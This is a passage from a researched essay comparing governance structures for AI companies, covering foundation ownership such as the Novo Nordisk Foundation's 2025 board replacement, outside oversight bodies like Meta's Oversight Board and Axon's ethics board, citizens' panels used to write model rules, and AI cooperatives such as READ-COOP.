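Evidence on profits is mixed. Thomsen's review describes a study by Børsting and colleagues of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, which found that they had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth than other companies. However, large foundation-owned firms earned more than other large firms, while small ones earned less than other small firms.

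Schröder and Thomsen looked beyond Denmark, comparing 97 listed foundation-owned companies with companies of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies' yearly return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the comparison group averaged 10%. They also seemed to cut fewer jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, although that result is statistically weak.

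They answer the selection problem by noting that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can predict profits that far ahead. This answer is only partial, because companies that foundations ran badly may have gone bankrupt or left the stock market before the study began, leaving the better-run ones in the sample. The safest conclusion is that a foundation can own a competitive company for a long time, which economists who think owners need a profit motive might not have expected.

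Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund the main Danish study, but the published article didn't mention this. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed the funding in *Corrigendum* and said that the grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom. Foundations also funded the international study. Thomsen's team reported many unflattering results, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but more research without foundation funding would be useful.

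Profits and survival are also the wrong measures for anyone who mainly wants to prevent harm. The closest evidence on harm comes from *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), which reports that listed foundation-owned companies have higher environmental and social scores and made larger commitments to cut emissions after the Paris climate agreement. This is encouraging, although the commitments don't show that emissions fell. The study also compares average scores, which are little help in predicting what a foundation would do if its company's most profitable product turned out to be dangerous.

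### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace most of the board of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The company had entered a very profitable market early, but rivals were catching up. Jacobsen (2025) reported in *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members* that the company ousted its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in May over concerns that it was losing its lead. In September his successor, Mike Doustdar, announced a plan that included about 9,000 job cuts.

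The foundation and the board then disagreed over who should oversee the recovery. The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and otherwise maintain continuity. The foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to a statement from the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025). The chairman, Helge Lund, said it had "not been possible to reach a common understanding", quoted in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk’s Chair, Vice Chair, Stepping Down in Board Shake-Up* (2025).

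The foundation controlled more than 70% of the votes, so the board had little room to contest its decision. On 21 October the company called a special shareholders' meeting. Lund stepped down on 14 November, along with the vice chairman and five other directors, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). The shareholders elected as chairman Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016. Four directors elected by employees kept their seats, as did Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company.

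The foundation replaced the board out of concern for the company's commercial performance. It gave Sørensen two objectives for his two or three years as chairman: to help the new management regain "growth momentum" and to find his successor. He said a quick change was best for "the company and its shareholders". The foundation also fully supported Doustdar's plan. Its explanation didn't mention drug prices or patients' access to treatment.

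The foundation has a decent defence. Danish law requires its board to serve the foundation's own purpose and interests, and a typical charter makes the company's survival part of that purpose. A weaker Novo Nordisk would also have less money for the dividends that fund medical research. But these reasons all favour higher profits. If the company gave up $1 billion of profit to make its drugs cheaper, the foundation's share of the loss would be more than $250 million. The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, would bear almost the same share of any profit OpenAI gave up.

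A theory from Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Thomsen would explain this. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they argue that a foundation board that is well separated from the company behaves like a "virtual owner". It judges the business much as an outside investor would, from reports and results. They found that greater distance was associated with better economic performance. Critics of OpenAI have good reasons to want less overlap between its two boards, but a more separate board might just become a stricter investor unless its members have a clear duty to consider something other than profit. At Novo Nordisk the distance has now shrunk, since one man chairs both the foundation's board and the company's.

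The foundation won easily, whereas OpenAI's board lost within days in November 2023. The foundation had prepared better, with its candidates ready on the day it announced the dispute. Its case was also much easier to make because it wanted the company to grow faster. Other shareholders had little reason to fight that, and no large supplier was offering to hire the staff. The episode shows that a foundation can remove directors quickly when it wants better results, but it is weak evidence that a foundation could win a fight to slow a profitable company down.

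Jørgensen, formerly of Novo Nordisk, will become chairman of Lundbeck, another foundation-owned Danish drug company (Jæger, 2026, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*). Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will run the Lundbeck Foundation from January 2027 (B.T., 2026, *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*). Both men know the industry and Denmark is a small country, but when foundations and companies recruit from the same circle, supervisors may expect to need a job from the people they supervise.

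### Foundations already involved in AI

Some of the profits from Novo Nordisk's drugs have paid for an AI supercomputer called Gefion, which opened in Denmark in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Danish state's export and investment fund own the company that Gefion belongs to. They put in about 700 million kroner (roughly $100 million), most of it from the foundation. Researchers and businesses use the machine for work such as drug discovery.

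Gefion provides a public benefit by giving people outside the big technology companies access to serious computing power, but it is tiny by those companies' standards. Anthropic's spending commitment to Google alone is more than a thousand times as large. Novo Nordisk is also among Gefion's users, so the foundation's gift to Danish science helps the company that pays it dividends.

Zeiss matters far more to AI because it supplies the mirrors for the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. These machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The technology took decades to develop, so it is a good example of what a patient owner can make possible. ASML also paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, which suggests that even a patient foundation may want help with a project this expensive.

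In principle, the Zeiss foundation could put great pressure on the AI industry by withholding the mirrors Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. It has no mandate to do so, and a refusal would also hurt makers of phones and medical equipment. Governments have used this bottleneck through export controls, which are more suitable because governments answer to voters.

An American example is Mozilla, whose non-profit foundation wholly owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. In 2025 its finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of this came from a deal that made Google the browser's default search engine. He warned that losing the deal could put Firefox out of business. A charity that owns all of a company can therefore still depend on another business, much as OpenAI's charity depended on Microsoft in 2023.

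Mozilla has put $30 million into a start-up, Mozilla.ai, that is meant to build trustworthy open-source AI. It has also been adding AI features to Firefox. When users complained about its plans in late 2025, Mozilla promised a switch to turn all these features off. Users had no vote, but their ability to change browsers was probably enough to make Mozilla respond.

### Would the form suit an AI company?

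The law professors Mark Ørberg and Ofer Eldar say that OpenAI's revised structure increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation, according to Copenhagen Business School's summary of their article. They contrast this structure with Anthropic's governance, which they consider more centred on the mission.

OpenAI resembles these companies in some ways, but its business is very different. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership needs a company with plenty of its own capital and enough cash coming in to finance much of its growth. Novo Nordisk had been selling insulin for decades before it became a giant. OpenAI is still years from a profit and relies on investors' money. Even if its foundation is patient, a company that needs new money every year also has to satisfy less patient investors.

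AI also changes much faster than the industries where foundations have done well. Thomsen expects patient owners to have an advantage in research-heavy businesses whose products sell for many years. AI developers do a lot of research, but they replace their best models every few months. Novo Nordisk's trouble came when its market began changing faster, and Sørensen cited the "fast-moving environment" as a reason not to wait four months for the ordinary shareholders' meeting.

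Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership had an extra financial advantage in the life sciences, where customers can't easily judge what they are buying. Patients can't test a drug at home, so they have to trust its maker, and they may find that easier when the owner has less interest in quick profit. People who use an AI model are in much the same position, since they can't check how it behaves in situations they haven't tried. But drug companies also need a regulator's permission before they sell a drug, so some of the trust credited to foundation ownership may come from regulation instead.

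American AI companies also lack a specialised foundation authority. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's charity among their many other duties, and Anthropic's trust has no public supervisor of this kind. A state could set up an agency like Denmark's fairly cheaply and give it the power to inspect records, appoint investigators and approve changes to a trust agreement. To deal with dangerous models, the state would still need technical staff at the agency or a separate safety regulator.

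AI founders could also give away their controlling votes permanently, as Danish founders do when they transfer their controlling shares to a foundation. Danish law also limits how far the founder's family can dominate the foundation's board. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, but not their special vote.

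## Outside oversight boards and citizens' panels

The guardians at OpenAI, Anthropic and Novo Nordisk can replace directors. Other companies have asked outsiders for advice or rulings without giving them shares or a say in who sits on the board. Some are experts, and others are ordinary people chosen to resemble the population. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee differs because it belongs to the charity that controls the company.

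Outsiders with no votes can influence a company only through the promises it has made to them and the embarrassment they can cause if it ignores them.

### Four boards of experts

| | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Google's AI council | Axon's AI ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2016 to 2018 | Nine days in 2019 | 2018 to 2022 | Since 2020 |
| Who chose the members | DeepMind had the final say | Google | Axon | Meta chose the first co-chairs; the Board now picks new members |
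| Money | DeepMind paid the costs | No protected fund | No protected fund | Meta pays into a trust and can't take the money back |
| Access | Broad, with no secrecy agreements | None before it closed | Axon was supposed to consult it before acting | Meta answers its questions |
| Binding power | None | None | None | Over individual posts and accounts, not policy |
| How it ended | The business moved to Google | Google dissolved it after protests | Nine of 12 members resigned | Still running, with money until 2028 |

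DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, ran a health business whose app, Streams, warned hospital staff about patients with kidney injuries. The business had nine independent reviewers, who could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense and whose only obligation was to publish a yearly report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised their "unfettered access" in comments published by the Science Media Centre.

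The reviewers used this freedom to hire a lawyer to examine DeepMind's use of patient records and to pay for a security audit, which found minor weaknesses that DeepMind then dealt with. They also asked the company to publish its contracts with public hospitals, and it put new ones on its website. At first they worked unpaid to show their independence. When the workload grew, they proposed a fee of £6,157 a year each, which was probably too small to influence their judgment.

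The reviewers complained in both 2017 and 2018 that DeepMind Health hadn't properly explained its relationship with Google. Five months after the second complaint, DeepMind announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team would join Google. The reviewers could see almost everything the business did, but DeepMind didn't need their consent for the move. The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. The reviewers had just agreed 12 principles with DeepMind and planned to judge the company against them every year.

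### Protest and resignation

Google's own council never gave any advice. Google announced it on 26 March 2019, with eight members to consider questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. One was Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April and said it was "going back to the drawing board" in a note added to Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*.

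Google's staff influenced the council more than it influenced the company. When a company alone chooses the members of an outside council, it can expect disputes over its choices. Google might have avoided some of the dispute by letting outside bodies nominate members or by consulting its staff first.

The case of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is more informative because the company had accepted its board's advice in 2019 not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, according to AI News.

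A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, responded by announcing that the company would develop the drones and place them in schools. According to Fortune (2022), he argued that only somebody else with a gun could currently stop a mass shooter, and that people needed better options. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board before going public, as Axon's operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

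Nine of the 12 members resigned. In their letter, published as the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions. Axon halted the drone project as they left, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Many others had also attacked the idea, but nine experts resigning within a week of the announcement must have made it much harder to defend.

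But board members can resign only once. When Axon bought a company that makes military drones in 2023, the nine who had resigned no longer had seats from which to object. Axon also returned to facial recognition, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of several thousand people. The board's advice had therefore held for about six years, longer than many laws on technology stay relevant, but only because Axon chose to follow it.

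### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the four that can overrule its company. People who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up can appeal to the Board after Meta has rejected their complaint. The Board chooses a few cases, checks Meta's decision against the company's rules and international human rights law, and publishes its reasons. Meta must follow the ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but can refuse.

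The Oversight Board (2026) reports that it received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, so its binding power covers a tiny number of posts. In 31 of those decisions, nearly half, Meta had reversed its original decision after the Board picked the case but before the Board ruled. This is rather to the Board's credit, since Meta apparently looks harder at a post when somebody is about to judge it.

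The effects are larger when a case leads to a new rule. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta was removing posts with a slogan that can mean "death to Khamenei" or, more loosely, "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board treated it as political speech, and Meta agreed to allow it. The number of Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

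Another case concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta relaxed its rule on the word, the daily number of posts that used it and got over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. A war or a protest can change how often people use such words, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But Meta did change both rules, and it probably wouldn't have done so then without the Board.

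### How much of the advice Meta followed

The Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure, 80% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025. But this counts every recommendation that Meta is carrying out or "exploring the feasibility of implementing", so it can include recommendations that Meta has yet to implement.

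The Board's own detailed count, from August 2025, is much more useful. The percentages below are shares of the 315 recommendations it had classified.

| What had happened to the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out in full, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Carried out in part, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta says it did this or already does it, but published no evidence | 47 | 15% |
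| Still in progress | 89 | 28% |
| Declined, left out or reframed | 72 | 23% |

About a third of the advice had led to a change that outsiders could confirm. The figure rises to about half if one accepts Meta's claims about the third row, and to close to 75% only if one also counts everything Meta was still working on.

Even the one-third figure is a rough guide, because recommendations vary a lot in difficulty and an extra paragraph on a help page counts as much as a new system for handling elections. A low figure is also not necessarily bad, since a board that asked only for things Meta already wanted to do would score 100%.

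It can be unclear whether Meta has implemented a recommendation. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring how well it protects elections and to publish the results. In June 2025 Meta reported that it had done this, with a framework of eight "pillars". But in October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of whether its election work was effective. By then Meta had wrongly acted against an account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president.

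The Board's influence also depends on how Meta's leaders see their interests. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticised the changes that April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One was to remove the word "transgenderism" from Meta's policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) still listed the same response in August 2026, although the change involves deleting only one word.

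The Board's record on AI is mixed. Meta began to label AI-made images and videos in 2024 after the Board recommended it, and over 29 days that October people saw more than 360 million labelled pieces of content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. But in May 2026 Meta refused to write separate rules for AI-generated content.

### Who pays for the judges

Meta committed $130 million to the Board at its launch and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't demand it back after a ruling it dislikes.

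Meta can stop adding to the Oversight Board's funding. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had significantly cut the Board's funding, planned more cuts, and had told members it might pay nothing after 2028. Meta had also been sending the Board fewer cases. Reuters reported that in May, Meta added $13 million to keep the Board going through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, thanked the company for its leadership.

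A body in this position can criticise Meta today but will need the company's goodwill in 2029. The co-chairs' blunt statement in October, five months after they received the money, is some evidence that the trust does its job. Outsiders cannot tell which cases the board would have taken on if its funding were more secure.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders once wanted a much stronger form of oversight than a review panel. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board, but it never said who was on it. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that a confidential agreement would give such a board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

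The founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence because they thought no single company should control technology as powerful as what they hoped to build. One of their ideas was to use a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks in 2021, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal.

Google's refusal isn't surprising, because the founders' plan would have had it keep paying for DeepMind's research while giving up control of the most valuable thing that research might produce. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google for money and computers. Its founders had sold their votes seven years earlier, so they could only ask Google to agree. Anthropic's founders were in a much better position because they included their plan for a trust in the company's first investment documents, and investors who disliked it could decline to invest.

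In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. The lab is now part of a company whose two founders hold most of the votes, and it has no outside body that can block a release.

### Asking ordinary people

Experts have careers in the field and may hope for grants or jobs from the company they judge, a conflict of interest that a bus driver chosen at random for a citizens' panel doesn't have. Several AI companies have asked the public to help write the rules for their models, with better results than a sceptic might expect.

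Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a written set of principles that the models use to evaluate their own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write one. They chose participants to match the country's adults by age, sex, income and region. Huang and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

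Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements from others. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis then sorted them into groups who tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by how well it did in every group. For each group, it works out

p = (votes to agree + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

and multiplies the results for all the groups together. The extra 1 and 2 stop a statement with only a few votes from getting an extreme score.

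Suppose everyone votes in a group of 900 people and a group of 100. If 90% of each group agree with a statement, it scores about 0.80. If everyone in the large group but only 40 people in the small one agree with a second statement, it scores only 0.40, even though it has more support overall (94% against 90%). A majority therefore can't simply outvote a minority, which is a sensible rule for a product that both groups will use.

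Researchers kept the statements that scored above a cutoff, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as instructions for a model. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution, but the public put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well at mathematics and language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

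The public's model was an experiment that Anthropic didn't sell, but in March 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff chose the cutoff, did the rewriting and decided what to adopt.

Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. Lawfare described it as a guide for training the model, not a charter of users' rights. Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, made a similar complaint in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*.

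OpenAI started by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out methods for "democratic inputs" to AI. One team, Konya and colleagues, had Americans discuss how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. The team used software to find points that people from different backgrounds agreed on, and a language model to turn these into draft rules. Experts and the public then revised the rules before a final vote. The resulting rules had between 75% and 81% support overall, and at least 70% in every group by age, religion, race and party. Each round took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

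At that price, a company could run a new panel every two weeks for about $260,000 a year, so cost isn't a good excuse for leaving the public out.

The grants didn't oblige OpenAI to adopt anything. Its later work on "collective alignment" was more closely tied to its products. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from a range of countries to rank four possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, it used a model to turn people's explanations into proposed changes, which its staff accepted, postponed or rejected.

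OpenAI staff accepted several proposals, mostly clarifications. They rejected one that would have let ChatGPT write political material tailored to particular users, because they feared mass persuasion. They postponed another that would have allowed erotica for adults. The rejection was probably right, and it shows that public support isn't always enough reason to adopt a proposal. But OpenAI was deciding a disagreement between itself and the public.

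Meta's community forums involve the most discussion. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them as deliberative polls. A representative sample answers a survey, reads briefing papers, talks in small groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again. A similar group that doesn't take part shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in 2022, and about 1,500 from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots in 2023. Most of the 2023 participants accepted chatbots that use past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it. A 2024 forum on AI agents covered five countries, including India and Nigeria.

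A deliberative poll reports participants' opinions as percentages, so someone at Meta has to decide how to respond to them. Meta publishes the results and says they inform its work, but it hasn't promised to adopt any of them, and it's difficult to trace a particular feature of its chatbots to a forum. In 2025 Stanford started a forum on AI agents that several companies share, including Meta, Cohere and Oracle. Sharing the forum makes it harder for any one company to hide an unwelcome result, but none of them has to act on the results.

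### Respectability without power

Critics argue that all these bodies make a company look accountable while its managers carry on as before. They say the company can cite its distinguished advisers or its panel of a thousand citizens whenever someone proposes a law.

The citizens' panels mostly considered how a chatbot should talk. No company asked them whether to release a more dangerous model, how fast to develop the next one, or who should get the profits, where the owners' interests differ most from the public's. The Polis method adds to this problem by discarding whatever the groups disagree about. Balanced information and respect for disabled people are good principles, but they require little sacrifice from Anthropic.

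The expert boards dealt with matters that cost money, and they won some of the arguments. Axon gave up facial recognition for six years and stopped its drone project. Meta restored posts that it had decided to remove and rewrote rules that affected millions of people. DeepMind published contracts, a smaller step that helps anyone checking what a company does with patients' records.

Most of these successes came when the company's reputation was at stake and the change cost little compared with the size of the business. None of the boards stopped a company from doing something central to its profits. Meta went ahead when it wanted to change its approach to speech in 2025, and so did DeepMind when it wanted to move its health business. To stop the release in the example, which earns $10 billion, an advisory board would have to threaten the company with embarrassment that would cost it more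 than $10 billion.

What people would have done without the board also matters. The public probably loses out if an advisory panel replaces a law, but a panel that exists alongside one can give regulators and journalists information they would otherwise never get. Meta's Board did this when it examined the special treatment of famous users' posts. It made 32 recommendations, and Meta then cut the time it took to deal with most of the cases by 96%.

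### Designing a board for an AI company

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to have oversight bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members whom the company can remove only for good cause, published reasons, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. They criticise Anthropic's trust for its "near-total opacity". They are recommending the model of their own employer, which may soon need new customers, but most of their proposals address failures seen elsewhere.

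A company should endow its oversight board up front, so that board members don't have to worry about what the company will think of them in three years' time. Reuters reported that Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year from 2024, although the Board's annual report describes a single payment of $30 million. A board that earned 4% on its investments would need an endowment of $750 million to spend $30 million a year indefinitely. That is about 1% of what Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund.

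The power to make binding decisions on individual cases would matter much more at an AI company than at Meta. People put billions of posts on Meta's platforms, and its Oversight Board can rule on only a few dozen a year. An AI company releases perhaps a dozen important models a year, so an outside board could rule on every one. The board would need its own technical staff and access to test results before each release. It would also need to be quick. Meta's Board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, and an AI company could tolerate a month's delay.

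The company might still break its promise. Axon's principles required it to consult its board, but it ignored them and faced no legal consequences. An AI company could write the board's powers into its charter, or into an agreement with an attorney general, as OpenAI did for its safety committee. The company should also specify what happens to the board if the company is sold or reorganised, a provision that would have helped DeepMind's reviewers.

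A citizens' panel could set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and the oversight board could then judge whether a particular model was within it. Experts are the right people to judge whether a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. But they have no special claim to decide whether that chance is acceptable in return for better medicine and cheaper software, because the answer depends on what people value.

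The panel's makeup would be controversial, because the risks extend beyond the United States. Anthropic asked only Americans. A panel of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 180 Indians and 40 Americans, and it's hard to imagine an American company, or the American government, letting that panel decide what to release.

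## Cooperatives that build or run AI

A cooperative gives votes to the people who use the business, work for it or supply it, whereas a company can ignore an outside panel because the panel has no votes. No leading AI developer is a cooperative, but a few small AI services are, and cooperatives have a long record in farming, banking and retail.

### How a cooperative works

A member usually joins a cooperative by buying a share at a low fixed price, and buying more shares normally brings no extra votes. Someone who puts $1 million into an ordinary company with $10 million of shares gets a tenth of the votes, but in a cooperative with 10,000 members they get one vote in 10,000.

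Shares in a cooperative pay little or no return, and a member who leaves gets back roughly what they paid, even if the business has grown. The surplus goes into reserves, lower prices, or payments based on how much each member bought, sold or worked. Many cooperatives make some reserves indivisible, so members can't divide that money among themselves even if they close the business. The members elect a board, which appoints the managers.

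*Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2003) created a Europe-wide legal form for cooperatives in which the number of members and the amount of capital can both vary. New members can therefore join without buying out old ones, but departing members may take capital with them.

Members want different things from different kinds of cooperative. The members of a user cooperative are its customers, who want a good service at a low price. Members of a worker cooperative want good pay and secure jobs. Members of a data cooperative supply information about themselves or their work and want a say in who uses it.

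### READ-COOP and its members

Transkribus is an AI service that turns pictures of old handwriting into searchable text. European universities built it with €10.6 million in EU grants. When the grants ended in 2019, the universities founded READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, to run it. The fullest account comes from Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. Most of them sat on READ-COOP's board, and one of the article's two reviewers did not approve it, so their figures are more useful than their favourable view of the cooperative.

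By October 2025 the cooperative had 261 members in 36 countries and more than 400,000 registered users, according to *Cooperative AI in the Archive* (Terras, 2025). That is about one member for every 1,500 users, and users who aren't members are customers without a vote.

A person can join READ-COOP for €250 and has one vote. An institution must buy at least four shares, for €1,000, and can get more votes by buying more, up to five votes for 20 shares. European law allows extra votes for members who make more use of a cooperative, but READ-COOP gives them to institutions that buy more shares, which slightly favours richer ones.

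The members have put in very little money. In October 2024, private individuals made up 45% of the 227 members and held 10% of the shares. If each individual held one share, members paid about €255,000 for all the shares, and the EU grants were about 40 times as large. Yearly membership fees probably brought in less than €40,000.

Most of READ-COOP's income comes from charging for pages and from large contracts with archives. The case study doesn't include a revenue figure, but staff costs were about 70% of revenue in 2024, when READ-COOP had the equivalent of 21 full-time employees. If each employee cost €60,000 a year, revenue would have been about €1.8 million.

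Under the *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022), READ-COOP's members elect the directors for up to three years, can dismiss them, and approve the accounts and the broad strategy. Members with a tenth of the votes can call a special meeting. If a tenth of members ask for specific information and give reasons, the board must answer in writing within four weeks, unless the information is confidential. Managers need a board decision for any contract above €50,000. At Anthropic, trustees can elect most of the board, but the board may never get to vote on a model release.

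Attendance at the cooperative's annual meeting, in person or by proxy, fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025. Those 29% held 41% of the votes. This is still good turnout for a cooperative. Terras and colleagues cite earlier research on British consumer cooperatives in which at least 95% of members took no part in governance.

The effect of the members' votes is harder to establish. Apart from the founding meeting's decisions in 2019, the statutes record only one members' vote, a unanimous one in 2021 to correct a misprint in a founding member's name. Transkribus began charging for most use in October 2020. Managers say they took members' views on pricing seriously, but the case study describes no vote in which members overruled the board.

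Thirty-four members of READ-COOP answered a 2023 survey. Of these, 62% thought a cooperative structure made a technology provider more transparent, but only 21% thought it made one more effective. About a quarter complained about costs. Some also disliked READ-COOP's decision to keep its core software and models closed, which it says is meant to stop larger companies from copying them.

Companies that make general-purpose AI models are now READ-COOP's main commercial threat, because those models have become much better at reading handwriting. In *Bringing AI back to the community* (Park, 2026), READ-COOP's directors said they would connect outside language models to Transkribus and wouldn't try to build large ones themselves. Users will have to opt in, since the outside companies don't offer the same control over data. Members will still govern the service, but they won't have a vote over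 some of the models it relies on.

### Other AI and data cooperatives

Swiss researchers founded MIDATA in 2015 as a non-profit cooperative for health data. People store their records on its platform and choose which research projects may use them. MIDATA doesn't pay people for their data, so nobody has a financial reason to agree to a study they dislike. The members elect its board. This helps because a patient alone can't negotiate with a drug company or check what it does with a file. But choosing who may use the data gives members no control over a model after a researcher has trained it.

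Several worker cooperatives, including Animorph in Britain and Fiqus in Argentina, do AI work for clients. Their members decide together which jobs to take, but the client usually decides what happens to the finished product.

Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly developed and hosted its own AI platform for others to use. An international directory listed 638 cooperatives with digital businesses in October 2024, including 67 software companies, but their combined market share is tiny. Before Transkribus, its future chairman Günter Mühlberger discussed a cooperative through which universities would buy text recognition at wholesale prices, but nobody set it up.

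### Hansmann's theory of ownership

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the Yale scholar Henry Hansmann gives a more general explanation for why investors own most large companies. He starts from the fact that a company deals with several groups, such as investors, workers, customers and suppliers. One group owns the company and the others rely on contracts.

Contracts are costly when the company can exploit people who can't easily leave or can't judge what they're getting. Ownership has costs too. Owners have to supervise managers, bear risk and agree with one another, and agreement is hardest when they want different things. Hansmann expects ownership to go to the group that makes this total smallest:

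the owners' cost of owning + every other group's cost of contracting

The table applies this to a large AI company, with invented costs in billions of dollars a year.

| Group | Cost if it has only a contract | Cost if it owns the company | Total cost if it owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Workers | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Users | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Data suppliers | 2 | 10 | 26 |

Two factors favor investor ownership of AI companies over cooperative ownership. Investors are hard to protect by contract because they pay for computers that lose value quickly and for research that may fail. They also agree with each other easily, since nearly all of them want more profit.

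Users have some reason to want to own an AI company, because they can't check how its model works and may build a business around it. But teenagers, banks and armies want very different things from a chatbot, and most users won't bother to attend members' meetings if they can easily switch to a rival.

Workers are better organised, and the company can't run without them. A worker cooperative would still have to decide what a famous researcher should earn compared with a receptionist, and the researcher could leave for a company that pays more. Members would also have their jobs and savings in one risky business.

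Data suppliers are the hardest to organise because millions of people wrote the text used to train today's models, and each contributed very little. Contracts have not protected them well. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement compensated authors but gave them no say in how the company would use books in future.

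The theory also explains READ-COOP fairly well. Grants had already paid for the technology, so suppose investors' cost of contracting falls to zero. The users are mostly archives, universities and historians who all want accurate transcriptions, so suppose their cost of ownership is 2 instead of 8. The total cost is then 7 under user ownership and 11 under investor ownership.

But Hansmann counts only the costs to groups that deal with the company. His total leaves out harm to people who have never used its models, so the owners who minimize that total could still be dangerous.

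### Survival, productivity and investment

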